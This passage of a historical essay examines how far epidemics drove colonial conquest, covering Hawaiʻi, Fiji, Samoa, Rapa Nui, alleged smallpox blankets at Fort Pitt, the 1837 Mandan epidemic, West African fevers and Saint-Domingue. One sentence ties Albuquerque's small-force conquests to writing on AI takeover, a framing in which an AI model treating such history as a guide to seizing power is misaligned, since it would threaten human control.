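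Depopulation weakened the chiefs' hold on the land. Their income came from the food and labour of the people who lived on it, and by the 1840s some of their rural estates had no tenants. The economist Sumner La Croix, quoted in the Punahou Bulletin's *Troubled Times*, adds that the chiefs could not expect to live long themselves. These conditions made private ownership attractive, because a chief could then sell or mortgage empty land. The Great Māhele of 1848 divided the land among the king, the chiefs and the government, and foreigners soon gained the right to buy it. The fields were also empty because chiefs had been moving workers into whaling and foreign trade, according to *Historical Reconstruction Reveals Recovery in Hawaiian Coral Reefs*.

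Sugar planters then bought land but could not find enough workers. The Hawaiian government brought in contract labourers from China and later from other countries, and many stayed. By 1890 Hawaiians made up less than half of the population. In 1887 an armed group, mostly of white residents, forced the king to accept a constitution that took away most of his power. In 1893 an American-led coup deposed his successor, Queen Liliʻuokalani.

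A historian quoted in *The unnatural history of Kāne‘ohe Bay* calls the population collapse the most important factor in Hawaiians' loss of their land and, eventually, their independence. The claim is convincing for land. If 300,000 Hawaiians had still been farming in 1848, planters would have found much less empty land and had much less need for foreign workers. The argument is weaker for the 1893 coup, because Hawaiians still greatly outnumbered Americans. The plotters succeeded with a small militia while marines from an American warship were ashore in Honolulu. The queen yielded to avoid bloodshed, and a larger Hawaiian population would not have changed the strength of the United States.

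Archer (2020) uses Hawaiʻi in *Precedents for a Pandemic* to argue against historians who treat disease as a side effect of colonial violence. Ill health transformed the islands' politics, work and family life during a century of self-rule. In Hawaiʻi, disease could do enormous damage without a colonial government, but it did not end the kingdom by itself.

### Measles in Fiji

Fijians had also survived terrible epidemics under their own chiefs. Around 1800, when European ships began to call, a wasting sickness called *lila balavu* spread through the islands, followed by dysentery. *Epidemics in Fiji's history* (Halter, Nicole and Subramani, 2023) cites an estimate that the two may have killed half the population. The dead included Banuve, the war chief of the small but politically influential island of Bau. Fiji nevertheless remained independent for more than seventy years, and Bau became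 its leading power.

On 10 October 1874, after years of conflict among the chiefs, Cakobau of Bau and other high chiefs ceded Fiji to Britain. The acting governor then invited Cakobau to Sydney, where measles was spreading. Cakobau and two of his sons caught it. The warship HMS *Dido* brought them home in January 1875, after a 19-day voyage. The new colony had no working quarantine system, the ship gave no warning of infection, and crowds came to greet Cakobau.

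Ten days later the colony's administrator, Edgar Layard, met nearly seventy chiefs from the mountains of Viti Levu, the main island, at the village of Navuso. He wanted to reassure them about the cession, which they had never agreed to. Some of his party were carrying measles. The two groups feasted, drank and exchanged gifts, and the chiefs took the virus home. The captain of the *Dido* also invited several of them to the port of Levuka to admire his ship. According to a June 1875 report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, seven went, and six of them had died by then.

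Halter and colleagues, drawing on Layard's own report, identify the guests at the meeting as chiefs of the interior. Shanks exaggerates in describing it as a gathering of all Fiji's high chiefs and thinking that nearly all 69 died, which would have left the country without leaders. Many coastal chiefs also died, including the three highest in the province of Nadroga, but Cakobau recovered.

One early report put the deaths too high. Hansard records that on 10 June 1875 the Earl of Shaftesbury asked the House of Lords about a telegram reporting 50,000 deaths. The later official figure was 40,000, about a quarter of the population, and the demographer Norma McArthur's calculations suggest 30,000 to 40,000.

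Differences in death rates among Fijians support the view of William Squire, the doctor who blamed the high mortality on a lack of food and care. Shanks reports that 6% of the Fijian police died, compared with about 20% of the general population. Even if only two-thirds of the police fell ill, their case fatality rate would have been 9%. They were young and fit, which may have helped, but they also had barracks, and colleagues who could fetch food and water.

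On the southern coast of Vanua Levu, Fiji's second-largest island, the villages from Nakobo to Waikava worked with a settler family, the Henrys. They turned Waikava's guest house into a hospital, and nobody died of measles. At Natewa Bay, in the same province, an average of 45 people died per village across 40 villages. Some people fled into the bush, where at least 110 died. The Henrys' villages may have had fewer cases, but the contrast is hard to explain by inherited weakness.

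The epidemic made British rule harder to establish in the mountains. Many people there believed foreigners had spread measles deliberately to take their land. They drove out Christian teachers, and within a year an alliance of mountain peoples was at war with the colonial government. Anger over the measles was one of the main causes. The government won, with many Fijians fighting on its side. Losing so many chiefs may have weakened the alliance, but without the epidemic there might have been no war.

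Shanks also blames the population loss for the arrival of Indian contract workers, which led to ethnic disputes that continue today. Their first ship, the *Leonidas*, came in 1879 with smallpox and cholera aboard, according to *‘Microcosm of the Pacific’*. But planters were already importing labourers from other Pacific islands before the measles came. Depopulation made the labour shortage worse, and Fijians could not relieve it because the colonial government kept them from working outside their villages, partly for fear that they would die out.

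Unlike the Great Māhele, British policy in Fiji kept most land under Indigenous ownership. The colonial government stopped most sales of Fijian land, and Indigenous Fijians still collectively own more than four-fifths of the country. A people could therefore lose a quarter of its population in four months and still keep most of its land if the law prevented outsiders from buying it.

### The two Samoas in 1918

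Germany and the United States divided Samoa in 1899, and New Zealand seized the German part, Western Samoa, in 1914. People on both sides of the border shared a language and ancestry, but very different governments were responsible for protecting them when pandemic influenza arrived in 1918.

The steamer *Talune* left Auckland at the end of October with influenza aboard. The military governor of Western Samoa had received no instructions to quarantine ships for influenza, and the passengers landed. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) estimates that 19–22% of the population died, the worst rate recorded for any country or territory in the pandemic. Food ran short, and there was little medical help.

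American Samoa began a strict quarantine on 23 November and made arriving passengers wait five days before landing. It recorded no deaths from influenza. At Western Samoa's death rate, about 1,600 of its 8,000 people would have died.

The comparison is unusually good, but American Samoa was also lucky. It had fewer people and less shipping, and its quarantine began weeks after the *Talune* had left Auckland. When influenza arrived in 1920, it caused no recorded deaths either, perhaps because the quarantine had kept it out until the virus became milder.

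McLeod and colleagues compared 11 places in the region, including these six:

| Place | Border control in 1918–19 | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict quarantine | 0 |
| Australian mainland | Strict quarantine | 2.4 |
| New Zealand | No systematic control | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial quarantine | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial quarantine | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

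Partial quarantine, which let passengers land if they had no symptoms, failed in both Fiji and Tahiti. New Zealand had no systematic border control and still lost less than 1% of its people, so wealth, medical care and previous exposure to influenza must have mattered as well as quarantine.

Some Pacific rulers had understood the value of quarantine a century earlier. In 1806 the chief of Oʻahu kept a ship with a sick man aboard out of Honolulu's inner harbour, because he remembered the epidemic of 1804. Penman and colleagues credit quarantine with keeping smallpox out of much of the Pacific. In the Caroline Islands, where it did get in, it killed 2,000 of 5,000 people in 1854.

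The influenza killed Samoan leaders at an even higher rate than other people. Shanks reports that 47% of the heads of families died, and 80% of the councillors who advised the government. He suspects that sick chiefs were more likely to get pneumonia because the followers who crowded around them exposed them to more bacteria. Many Samoans blamed New Zealand for the epidemic, and their resentment fed the Mau, a mass movement for self-government in the 1920s, even though the loss of so many leaders might have made them easier to rule. Western Samoa became independent in 1962, before any other Pacific island colony.

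### Raiders, annexation and settlers

Slave raids and disease together devastated Rapa Nui. In 1862 and 1863, raiders from Peru carried off about 1,500 people, including many of the island's leaders, to work as labourers. Most soon died. After foreign governments protested, Peru sent some of the survivors home. Smallpox broke out among them on the voyage, and the few who reached the island infected people already short of food and leaders. Other islanders left with missionaries in 1871, partly to escape a French adventurer who was taking over the land for sheep. Only about 110 people remained in 1877. When Chile annexed the island eleven years later, the islanders had no realistic means of resisting. Depopulation did open the way to foreign control here, but the smallpox outbreak was itself a result of the raids.

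Another ship returning captives from Peru carried smallpox to the Marquesas in 1863, two decades after France had annexed them. *Genetic characterization of populations in the Marquesas Archipelago* gives a population of about 80,000 when Europeans arrived and just over 2,000 by the early twentieth century, a fall of about 97%. The starting figure is rough, but few peoples suffered a worse decline. Much of the decline happened under French rule, so that part cannot have helped France take the islands. Tahitians, whose numbers had also fallen heavily, fought the French for about three years in the 1840s before giving in.

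Tonga also had deadly measles and influenza epidemics, yet no foreign power annexed it. Britain took charge of its foreign relations in 1900, but the Tongan monarchy continued to govern at home. By then Tonga had a centralised government, and its law forbade the sale of land to foreigners.

In Aotearoa New Zealand, the Māori population fell from perhaps 100,000 in 1769 to about 42,000 in 1896, through disease, war and the loss of land. But Māori remained formidable opponents. Britain needed some 12,000 imperial troops to fight them in the 1860s, as well as colonial forces and Māori allies, and the wars lasted until 1872.

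Immigration did more than disease to make Māori a minority in New Zealand. There were only about 2,000 settlers in 1840, but they outnumbered Māori by about 1858 and reached 100,000 around 1861. Even if the Māori population had not fallen at all, the settlers would have overtaken it only about three years later than they did.

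## Was smallpox ever spread on purpose?

At Fort Pitt in 1763, British soldiers and traders tried to infect Native Americans with smallpox. Writers have alleged similar attempts in many other epidemics, including the one at Sydney in 1789. The evidence for these allegations ranges from good to non-existent.

Showing that someone spread smallpox on purpose requires evidence that they wanted to infect people, that they tried to, and that people fell ill as a result. Popular writers often prove one of these and assume the rest.

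Many deaths were also neither fully planned nor fully accidental. A captain who keeps going upriver with smallpox aboard because turning back would cost money is knowingly negligent, even if he wishes nobody harm. A government that drives people out of an infected camp may only want them gone, but it can predict that some will carry the disease home.

### Two blankets and a handkerchief

In May 1763 peoples of the Great Lakes and the Ohio valley, inspired by the Ottawa war leader Pontiac, rose against the British. Delaware, Shawnee and Mingo fighters besieged Fort Pitt, in what is now Pittsburgh. On 16 June its commander, Captain Simeon Ecuyer, reported that smallpox had broken out in the crowded fort and that he had built a separate hospital for the patients.

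Late on 23 June two Delaware leaders, Turtle's Heart and Mamaltee, asked for a meeting. The next day they urged the British to leave while they still could, and the British refused. William Trent, a trader and militia captain, wrote in *William Trent's Journal, 1763* that "out of our regard to them" the British gave the visitors two blankets and a handkerchief from the smallpox hospital. He added, "I hope it will have the desired effect."

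Trent's trading firm then billed the army £2 13s. 6d. for two blankets and two handkerchiefs, to replace those taken from patients "to Convey the Smallpox to the Indians". The historian Elizabeth Fenn prints the invoice in a 2000 article. Ecuyer certified it and General Thomas Gage later approved payment, so the act had official sanction, at least after the fact. The invoice lists one more handkerchief than the journal, but the two records otherwise agree.

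Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in chief, probably had nothing to do with the episode, although he is the man most people associate with it. He did discuss the idea in letters that summer with Colonel Henry Bouquet, who was about to lead reinforcements to the fort and had told him about the outbreak there. In a memorandum sent with a letter of 7 July, Amherst asked whether they could send smallpox among the hostile tribes. Bouquet promised on 13 July to try it with blankets. Three days later Amherst approved, and urged him to try any other method that could "Extirpate this Execreble Race". No known document shows that Bouquet kept his promise.

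The web page *Jeffrey Amherst and Smallpox Blankets* concludes that these letters "remove all doubt" about the stories. They do remove any doubt about what Amherst wanted. But he made his proposal 13 days after the meeting at the fort, and Fenn thinks that he and the men there most likely had the same idea independently. (The web page misdates Trent's entry to 24 May, before the siege had even begun.)

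Smallpox certainly killed people in the area. Gershom Hicks, who escaped from the Shawnee and Delaware in April 1764, reported that it had killed 30 or 40 Mingoes, as many Delawares and some Shawnees. That September a colonel in Virginia wrote that the Shawnees were still dying fast and could put up little resistance. The Delaware leader Killibuck later said that sickness had killed 149 Shawnee men in three months, as well as women and children.

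These deaths are much harder to connect to the blankets. Hicks said the disease had been raging "since last spring", which suggests it began before 24 June. John M'Cullough, a fifteen-year-old captive, traced it to a raid in central Pennsylvania on settlers who had smallpox. Fenn calls the timing "uncanny" but accepts that the epidemic may well have had several sources.

Philip Ranlet, who examines the incident in *The British, the Indians, and smallpox* (2000), doubts that the gift infected anyone. *Did Colonists Give Infected Blankets to Native Americans as Biological Warfare?* (Kiger, 2018) quotes his reasons. Ranlet thinks that the infection on the blankets was too old to catch, that smallpox had reached the fort from the Native Americans, and that anyone susceptible among them had already had it. He also thinks Trent would have boasted if the scheme had worked.

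Some of Ranlet's arguments are weak. If everyone susceptible had already had smallpox, it could not have been killing Shawnees fifteen months later. And Trent, shut up in a besieged fort, may never have learned what happened to the two men or their families. But because the virus was already circulating, the burden of proof falls on those who blame the blankets, not on Ranlet, and nobody can show that the blankets infected anyone.

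### Was Fort Pitt unusual?

Fenn argues that such plans may have been fairly common. Two groups of British officers came up with the same scheme during a single outbreak, which suggests that the idea came easily to them. People had understood for decades that smallpox was contagious, and towns quarantined patients and burned their clothes. The rules of war were little obstacle. Emmerich de Vattel's *The Law of Nations* (1758) prohibited poisoned weapons but allowed nations to join together to exterminate "savage" peoples. Because epidemics were common in wartime, a culprit could always deny responsibility.

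Much of the evidence consists of accusations, and Fenn admits that many of them are doubtful. The Potawatomi, who fought for the French, believed that the English had given them smallpox in 1757. They more likely caught it during the attack on British prisoners leaving Fort William Henry, many of whom were sick. An Ottawa tradition describes smallpox being sold to the Ottawa in Montreal in a sealed tin box, but the French then held the city and had no reason to infect their own allies.

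White Americans made the same charge against the British during the Revolution. In December 1775 George Washington could hardly believe a report that the enemy was sending infected civilians out of Boston, but he gave it some credence a week later, when smallpox appeared among the refugees. At Quebec, several American witnesses blamed the British commander, Guy Carleton, for the epidemic that ruined their army. But smallpox was already all around the city, and Carleton later treated sick American prisoners humanely.

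The best evidence of deliberate spread in the American Revolutionary War is a letter of July 1781 from the British general Alexander Leslie, who commanded at Portsmouth, Virginia. Many enslaved people had fled to the British in the hope of freedom, and more than 700 Black people with smallpox had come down the river to Portsmouth. Leslie wrote that he would "distribute them about the Rebell Plantations", a plan whose first victims were the sick refugees. He may partly have wanted to get rid of people he could not feed, but he must have known that they would infect others.

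Fenn suggests that we have so few documents because the culprits did not record their actions. That is possible, but missing documents are not evidence of hidden plots. The men at Fort Pitt evidently felt so little shame that they claimed the handkerchiefs as an expense, and if officers had often done the same thing, historians ought to have found more such records. Kelton told Kiger that Fort Pitt is "the one documented case that we have". As in his work on the Cherokee, he puts far more of the blame on the burning of corn and houses.

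### The steamboat *St. Peter's*

The Mandan farmed and traded on the upper Missouri River, in what is now North Dakota. In the summer of 1837 they numbered about 1,600 to 2,000 and lived close together in large domed lodges of earth and timber. The *St. Peter's*, owned by a fur company in St. Louis, brought trade goods up the river once a year.

| Date in 1837 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17 April | The *St. Peter's* leaves St. Louis |
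| About 29 April | A crewman has a fever by the time the boat reaches Fort Leavenworth, and the captain refuses to put him ashore |
| Early May | People on board recognise the illness as smallpox |
| 5 June | Joshua Pilcher, a government agent, leaves the boat and warns the Sioux to keep away from the river |
| 19 June | The boat stops overnight at Fort Clark, beside the Mandan villages, and people from the boat join a party ashore |
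| 28 June | The boat stops for an hour on its way back |
| 14 July | The first recorded Mandan death from smallpox |
| October | Only 138 Mandan are reportedly still alive |

*Did the U.S. Army Distribute Smallpox Blankets to Indians?* (Brown 2006) sets out the rival accounts of how the virus got ashore. Francis Chardon, the trader in charge of Fort Clark, said that a Native man had stolen a blanket from a sick passenger. William Fulkerson, the government's agent for the Mandan, told much the same story. Pilcher instead pointed to three women of the neighbouring Arikara people, who had caught smallpox on board and left the boat at the fort. Modern researchers think direct contact is a more likely source than a blanket, and the party provided plenty of it.

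The dates suggest that the infection came ashore at the first stop. Smallpox usually incubates for about twelve days, so someone infected on 28 June would have fallen ill around 10 July and could hardly have died by the 14th. Infection on 19 June would leave nearly two weeks between falling ill and dying.

The Mandan fell from 1,600–2,000 people to 138, a loss of 91–93%. Even if every Mandan caught smallpox, that is about three times the loss that WHO's upper figure for the case fatality rate would predict. Some of the oldest should also have been immune, since smallpox had struck the Mandan in the early 1780s. Survivors who fled or joined other peoples may account for part of the difference. The rest is hard to explain without the hunger and crowded lodges already described.

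The neighbouring Hidatsa lost about 70% of their people and the Arikara about 50%. Many of them were away at summer hunting camps when the disease broke out. In August, Chardon noted that Hidatsa guards were turning back anyone who came from Fort Clark. In a possibly inauthentic speech preserved with Chardon's journal, the dying Mandan chief Four Bears, an old friend of the traders, tells his people to rise up and kill every white man.

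### Ward Churchill's army blankets

Ward Churchill, a professor of ethnic studies at the University of Colorado, blamed the epidemic on the US Army. In several essays published between 1994 and 2003, he wrote that soldiers at Fort Clark had given the Mandan blankets from a military smallpox infirmary in St. Louis. He claimed that when people fell ill, army doctors told them to scatter, which spread the disease across the plains.

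Brown checked these essays against Churchill's own sources. Fort Clark was a private trading post with no soldiers or doctor, and the nearest garrison was more than 800 miles away. Churchill's main source was a book by the demographer Russell Thornton, but the Los Angeles Times' *Colorado Professor Faces Claims of Academic Fraud* reported that Thornton had written nothing about infected army blankets. He thought people on the steamboat, perhaps the deckhands who unloaded it, had passed on the disease.

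Churchill also credited Thornton with death tolls that Thornton never gave, rising from at least 125,000 in 1994 to as many as 400,000 in 2003. Thornton told a reporter that "the history is bad enough" without embellishment. His figures for particular peoples add up to fewer than 25,000, although he noted that some other peoples' losses went unrecorded.

The general idea predates Churchill. *Jeffrey Amherst and Smallpox Blankets* quotes a 1987 book in which Ann Ramenofsky says the army sent contaminated blankets to Plains peoples, citing a 1945 history of smallpox. But Brown lists that 1945 history among the works that trace the 1837 epidemic to the steamboat.

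A university committee found that Churchill had misrepresented his sources and made up the St. Louis infirmary. Brown considers the entire story a fabrication. The committee did not go that far, because some Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara traditions hold that white people spread the disease deliberately. Other traditions describe an accident, and the committee found none that singled out the army. The university dismissed Churchill in 2007, according to the American Association of University Professors' *Report on the Termination of Ward Churchill*. The investigation followed an uproar over his essay about the September 11 attacks, which is a reason to suspect the university's motives but does not affect the comparison with Thornton's book, which anyone can repeat.

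Fulkerson asked Captain Bernard Pratte to put the first patient off the boat. Pratte, a principal in the company that owned it, refused to do so or to turn back, and Brown holds him mainly responsible for the epidemic. Pratte's company wanted the Mandan alive as customers, so he had no motive to kill them. But he knew he had smallpox on board and kept to his schedule. This was documented, knowing neglect, and it killed many more people than the gift at Fort Pitt could have.

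### Vaccines for some

By 1837 a safe vaccine had existed for about forty years, and governments had sometimes made real efforts to share it. In 1803 the Spanish Crown sent an expedition to carry it to its colonies. The US Congress authorised the first large vaccination programme for Native Americans in 1832. A history of the Indian Health Service, quoted in *Jeffrey Amherst and Smallpox Blankets*, suggests that the programme was probably meant more to protect American soldiers than Native Americans.

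The vaccination programme stopped short of the Mandan. Lewis Cass, the secretary of war, ordered that no surgeon go farther up the Missouri than their villages, and preferably no farther than the Arikara. Distance and cost may have influenced him, but senior officials in Washington were also openly hostile to the peoples of the upper river. Some Arikara may have received the vaccine in 1832, which would help explain why they lost fewer people than the Mandan. Their absence on the hunt would also help explain the difference.

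There seems to have been no vaccine to withhold from the Mandan, although Churchill claimed that the army had left some meant for them in a storeroom. At Fort Union, farther up the river, traders tried to make their own with only a medical textbook to guide them, and failed. After the epidemic, Pilcher asked his superiors for the means to vaccinate, something the government had already had five years to do. He thought vaccination might save 15,000 or 20,000 lives, but warned that it would be delicate work because people would blame the vaccine for any death that followed.

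### The expulsions from Victoria

In March 1862 a ship from San Francisco brought smallpox to Victoria, the capital of the British colony of Vancouver Island. Many Haida, Tsimshian and other northern people were camping near the town to trade and work. The colonial police ordered them to leave and burned their camps, and gunboats escorted some of the canoes away. The travellers took the virus home. It spread hundreds of miles up the coast and into the interior of what is now British Columbia, and probably killed well over 10,000 people.

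The colonists wanted the camps gone because they knew smallpox was contagious, so they could have foreseen that infected people would spread it when they went home. The obvious alternative was to quarantine and vaccinate people near Victoria, and some colonists tried this. A doctor vaccinated several hundred of the local Songhees people, many of whom then isolated themselves on an island and survived.

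Tom Swanky's *The Smallpox War in Nuxalk Territory* goes further and argues that officials and land speculators spread the disease deliberately to clear the country for settlement. The editor who introduced Decker's review of *Beyond Germs* called Swanky's book "controversial". Historians have generally accepted that the expulsions spread the epidemic, but not that there was a plan to infect people. There is no known equivalent of Trent's journal or the invoice. The vaccination of the Songhees also counts against a single scheme to destroy every Indigenous people in the region. It is weaker evidence against Swanky's accusations about particular traders and speculators farther north, which must be judged on evidence about those men. For now, the expulsions are best described as a policy that predictably spread disease.

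### How unplanned were the epidemics?

Planned infection changes the larger history very little. The gift of blankets at Fort Pitt came more than two centuries after smallpox reached Mexico. Even if the blankets caused every death that Hicks and Killibuck reported, the total would be a few hundred.

Neglect is a bigger problem than deliberate infection for the claim that disease was unplanned. Jones quotes McNeill's phrase that diseases acted "independent of human intention". That was true of the smallpox that entered Tenochtitlan in 1520, when neither side could do much to stop it. It is only partly true of the 1837 epidemic among the Mandan. Nobody intended to infect them, but Pratte could have turned back and Cass could have sent a surgeon.

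In every century, colonisers rarely caused epidemics on purpose. Their control over epidemics grew with quarantine and inoculation, and then with vaccination after 1800. In 1862 the authorities in Victoria could not choose whether smallpox arrived, but they had a good deal of influence over where it spread.

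## What happened where disease gave Europeans no advantage?

In Mexico and Australia, smallpox struck people who had no immunity to it, while most of the invaders were immune. Elsewhere, Europeans fought people who had lived with the same diseases for centuries, or who survived local fevers that killed Europeans in huge numbers. If epidemics were essential to European conquest, Europeans should have failed in those other places, or at least done much worse.

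### The Portuguese on the Zambezi

In 1569 King Sebastian of Portugal appointed Francisco Barreto to conquer the Mutapa Empire, a gold-producing state south of the Zambezi River in southern Africa. Barreto left Portugal with 1,000 men, more than Cortés had when he landed in Mexico. Sizzltek's *Zimbabwean–Portuguese conflicts* reports that he reached the river port of Sena with 700 soldiers in May 1571, and that malaria and the rainy season then hit them hard. Their horses also fell ill, probably from an infection that tsetse flies carry. Barreto suspected poison and had many local inhabitants killed.

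Barreto eventually marched inland with about 560 men. They fought off a much larger African force, but hunger, thirst and repeated attacks drove them back before they reached the mines. He died at Sena in 1573. His successor reached some of the goldfields by another route, found that extracting the gold would take a great deal of labour, and withdrew.

Disease clearly helped to defeat Barreto, but it does not explain why the Portuguese later lost the plateau south of the river. Portuguese traders and adventurers gained a foothold there during the seventeenth century, but Changamire Dombo, the ruler of the Rozvi, drove them out in the 1690s. According to *Treatise on the Rivers of Cuama* (2024), an edition of a Portuguese account of the region, the Rozvi then confined the Portuguese to the Zambezi lowlands until the early nineteenth century. The lowlands were hotter and more malarial than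 the plateau, so if disease had decided where the Portuguese could live, they would have kept the plateau and given up the lowlands.

### Death rates in West Africa

The West African coast was even deadlier for Europeans. The historian Philip Curtin (1961), in *The White Man's Grave*, gives these figures:

| Europeans in West Africa | Period | Deaths per 1,000 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, in their first year | Late eighteenth century | 300–700 |
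| Those who survived the first year | Late eighteenth century | 80–120 |
| British enlisted men | 1819–36 | 483 |
| British officers | 1819–36 | 209 |
| Officials on the Gold Coast | 1881–97 | 76 |
| Officials in Lagos | 1881–97 | 53 |

At the death rate of 1819–36, the British army needed 483 replacements a year for every 1,000 enlisted men it kept on the West African coast. Fevers caused most of the deaths. In Sierra Leone they then killed about 410 of every 1,000 white soldiers a year, but only 2.5 of every 1,000 African soldiers.

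The main killers were malaria and yellow fever, both spread by mosquitoes. Malaria killed many African children. Survivors had some protection, but only as long as mosquitoes kept reinfecting them. Yellow fever is usually mild in children and leaves survivors immune for life. Some West Africans also had inherited resistance to malaria from sickle-cell trait, but Curtin thought the striking differences came overwhelmingly from childhood infection. British soldiers arrived without this acquired immunity, so these fevers were in effect virgin-soil epidemics among them.

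Settlement was nearly impossible in these conditions. In April 1792, 269 colonists left England for Bulama, an island off what is now Guinea-Bissau. By November 1793 all but nine had died or deserted. The Sierra Leone Company, which founded a more successful settlement at about the same time, initially lost 49% of its European staff. It lost only 17% of its senior employees, who received better care.

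By 1830 the British government had decided to withdraw as many Europeans as possible from Sierra Leone and eventually to give their posts to men of African descent. It never fully did so, partly because the navy needed a base for its patrols against the slave trade. Disease made a large European presence very hard to sustain, but small numbers of European merchants and officials had worked on the coast for centuries despite the death rate.

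### How much did quinine matter?

Quinine, from the bark of the South American cinchona tree, suppresses malaria. British doctors had used the bark since the seventeenth century, but many lost faith in it after the 1790s because it did not work against yellow fever, which they could not reliably distinguish from malaria. Instead they bled their patients, sometimes taking more than 100 of the body's roughly 180 ounces of blood, and gave them huge doses of a mercury compound. Curtin thinks this treatment caused some of the deaths.

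Expeditions up the Niger River changed doctors' minds about quinine. One in 1832–34 lost 83% of its Europeans, and a government expedition in 1841–42 lost 35%. T. R. H. Thomson, a surgeon on the second, experimented on himself and stayed well while taking six to ten grains of quinine every day. When he went home and stopped taking it, he came down with malaria. Nobody died on William Baikie's 1854 expedition, which used quinine throughout and went farther up the Niger and its main tributary than any Europeans had gone before.

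Curtin estimates that medical reforms in the 1840s cut European deaths on shore by at least half. Quinine was probably the most important reform, but doctors also largely gave up heavy bleeding at about the same time. Baikie at first gave more credit to his choice of season than to quinine. Comparing the enlisted men of 1819–36 with the officials of the 1880s and 1890s gives a fall of 84–89%, but this exaggerates the change because officials lived more like officers. Compared with the officers, the fall was 64–75%.

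Curtin called these reforms a "permissive factor" in the later conquest of Africa, meaning they helped make it possible but did not cause it. Other historians have gone further and treated quinine as a precondition, a view William Cohen disputed in *Malaria and French Imperialism* (1983). The French used little quinine even in the early twentieth century, and many still died of malaria, yet their empire kept growing. On one campaign in the French Sudan, now Mali, the death rate among the French was 280 per 1,000.

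The French managed this by recruiting Africans in the territories they had conquered and sending them to conquer others. With fewer Europeans in combat, fewer died. Once a colony was under control, better housing and transport reduced the death rate further. Cohen therefore reverses the usual explanation and argues that conquest lowered the death rate more than medicine did.

Curtin's later book *Disease and Empire* (Curtin 1998) gives Cohen some support. It shows that death rates among European soldiers fell by nearly 90% between 1815 and 1914, but mainly in barracks. On tropical campaigns, disease killed soldiers at rates as high as ever. When France invaded Madagascar in 1895, disease killed thousands of its soldiers and combat killed only a few dozen, but France still took the island.

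The dates also suggest that quinine did not trigger the conquest of tropical Africa. Europeans on the coast were using it routinely by about 1850, but European states conquered most of the region only after 1880. Quinine made it much easier to keep European officials, traders and missionaries alive, and exploration would have been slower without it, but the conquests depended more on African soldiers, who already had some immunity.

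### Yellow fever in Saint-Domingue

Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was France's richest colony until enslaved people rose up in 1791. France abolished slavery there in 1793–94, and by 1801 the formerly enslaved general Toussaint Louverture was governing it with little regard for the French government.

Britain had already tried to take the colony. In *Yellow Fever in the 1790s*, Geggus (1979) used the army's regimental returns to find that about 12,700 of the 20,200 British soldiers sent there between 1793 and 1798 died, about 95% of them from disease. The 82nd Foot arrived with nearly 1,000 men and had 31 left three years later. Some later historians repeat an exaggerated figure of 50,000 deaths.

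The colony was less deadly before the revolution. Its French garrison then lost an average of 6.25% of its men a year, and only 2.86% by 1786, whereas British regiments usually lost 50–75%. In peacetime, Europeans arrived a few at a time and lived among people who were mostly immune, so an infected mosquito often bit somebody who could not pass on the virus. In wartime, thousands of susceptible young men crowded into the ports. Poor food, heavy drinking and bad sanitation made matters worse.

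The historian John McNeill believed that people of West African descent had some inherited immunity to yellow fever. *The Question of Racial Immunity to Yellow Fever in History and Historiography* (2015) makes a strong case that they had none. In recent West African epidemics, the disease has killed between a fifth and a half of the people who fell ill. When it reached Philadelphia in 1793, after an absence of more than thirty years, it killed about one in ten Black residents and a similar share of white ones. The people of Saint-Domingue were mostly immune because they had caught it earlier in life.

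Napoleon sent his brother-in-law, General Charles Leclerc, to recover the colony. The troops landed in February 1802, and for three months they were winning. According to *El virus mortífero* (Murgueitio Manrique, 2025), they had defeated Louverture's army by the end of March, though about 4,000 of them had died. Louverture surrendered in early May, and the French deported him in June. Several of his generals, including Jean-Jacques Dessalines and Henri Christophe, had gone over to the French.

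Yellow fever broke out in April. Within nine months of landing, the expedition had lost almost 25,000 of its 35,000 men, according to Geggus. This total includes fairly heavy losses in battle, and Murgueitio Manrique puts the deaths from disease at 21,000 or more. Then news arrived that France had restored slavery in Guadeloupe, another of its Caribbean colonies. Black soldiers deserted Leclerc in large numbers, Dessalines and Christophe turned against him, and he died of the fever in November. War with Britain resumed in 1803, British ships blockaded the ports, and the last French troops in the west of the island surrendered that autumn. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

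The revolutionaries expected yellow fever to help them, though they had not brought it to the island. *Ecology, Epidemics and Empires* (John McNeill, 1999) quotes Dessalines promising his followers that the French would soon "fall ill and die like flies". *Failure to Plan* (Turner and Sapp, 2023) credits Louverture with deliberately confining the French to the ports, where the fever was worst. Louverture may have planned this, but he was a prisoner for much of the epidemic. Murgueitio Manrique also points out that the French chose to garrison the ports against another rising when they could have moved to the cooler mountains.

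Philippe Girard, who has studied the French navy's part in the expedition, accepts that guerrilla warfare, yellow fever and the renewed war with Britain helped cause the defeat, and adds the army's misuse of its ships as another cause. He notes that the main fleet left France only in mid-December, after weeks of delay. An earlier start would have given Leclerc more time before the fever season.

The case that yellow fever decided this war is at least as strong as the case that smallpox decided the conquest of Mexico. Leclerc lost about 70% of his men, probably a much larger share than the Aztecs lost in 1520. But he also relied on local soldiers, who left him when they learned that France intended to restore slavery. Without the fever, the French could have held the ports for much longer, but it is less clear that they could have forced several hundred thousand people back into slavery.

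Elsewhere in the Caribbean, invaders sometimes won before the fever could stop them. Defenders usually had to hold out for only three to six weeks before disease ruined a besieging army. In 1655 an English force took control of Jamaica within a week. By November 47% of the soldiers were dead, but England kept the island.

### Ports in the Indian Ocean

Smallpox and measles had circulated in India and around the Indian Ocean long before the Portuguese arrived in 1498. Most local adults, like most European adults, had survived them. If anything, disease favored the local population, because malaria and dysentery killed many Europeans.

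The Portuguese still won several victories there with very small forces. Afonso de Albuquerque, a commander whom writers on AI takeover also cite, captured Goa in 1510, lost it within months and took it again that November. In 1511 he captured Malacca, one of the richest ports in Southeast Asia, with little more than 1,000 men. He secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515, but failed to take Aden.

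John McNeill attributes European success in the Indian Ocean mainly to command of the sea. A besieged port could not expect relief in time, so besiegers often won. He adds that the region had malaria but no yellow fever, which let armies survive a long siege. Albuquerque also had local help, notably from Timoja, a Hindu privateer who encouraged him to attack Goa.

These victories show that a few ships and a thousand men could take a large city without help from an epidemic, but not that they could take an empire. The Portuguese held ports and narrow strips of coast, while much stronger states still ruled the interior.

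### How the East India Company took Bengal

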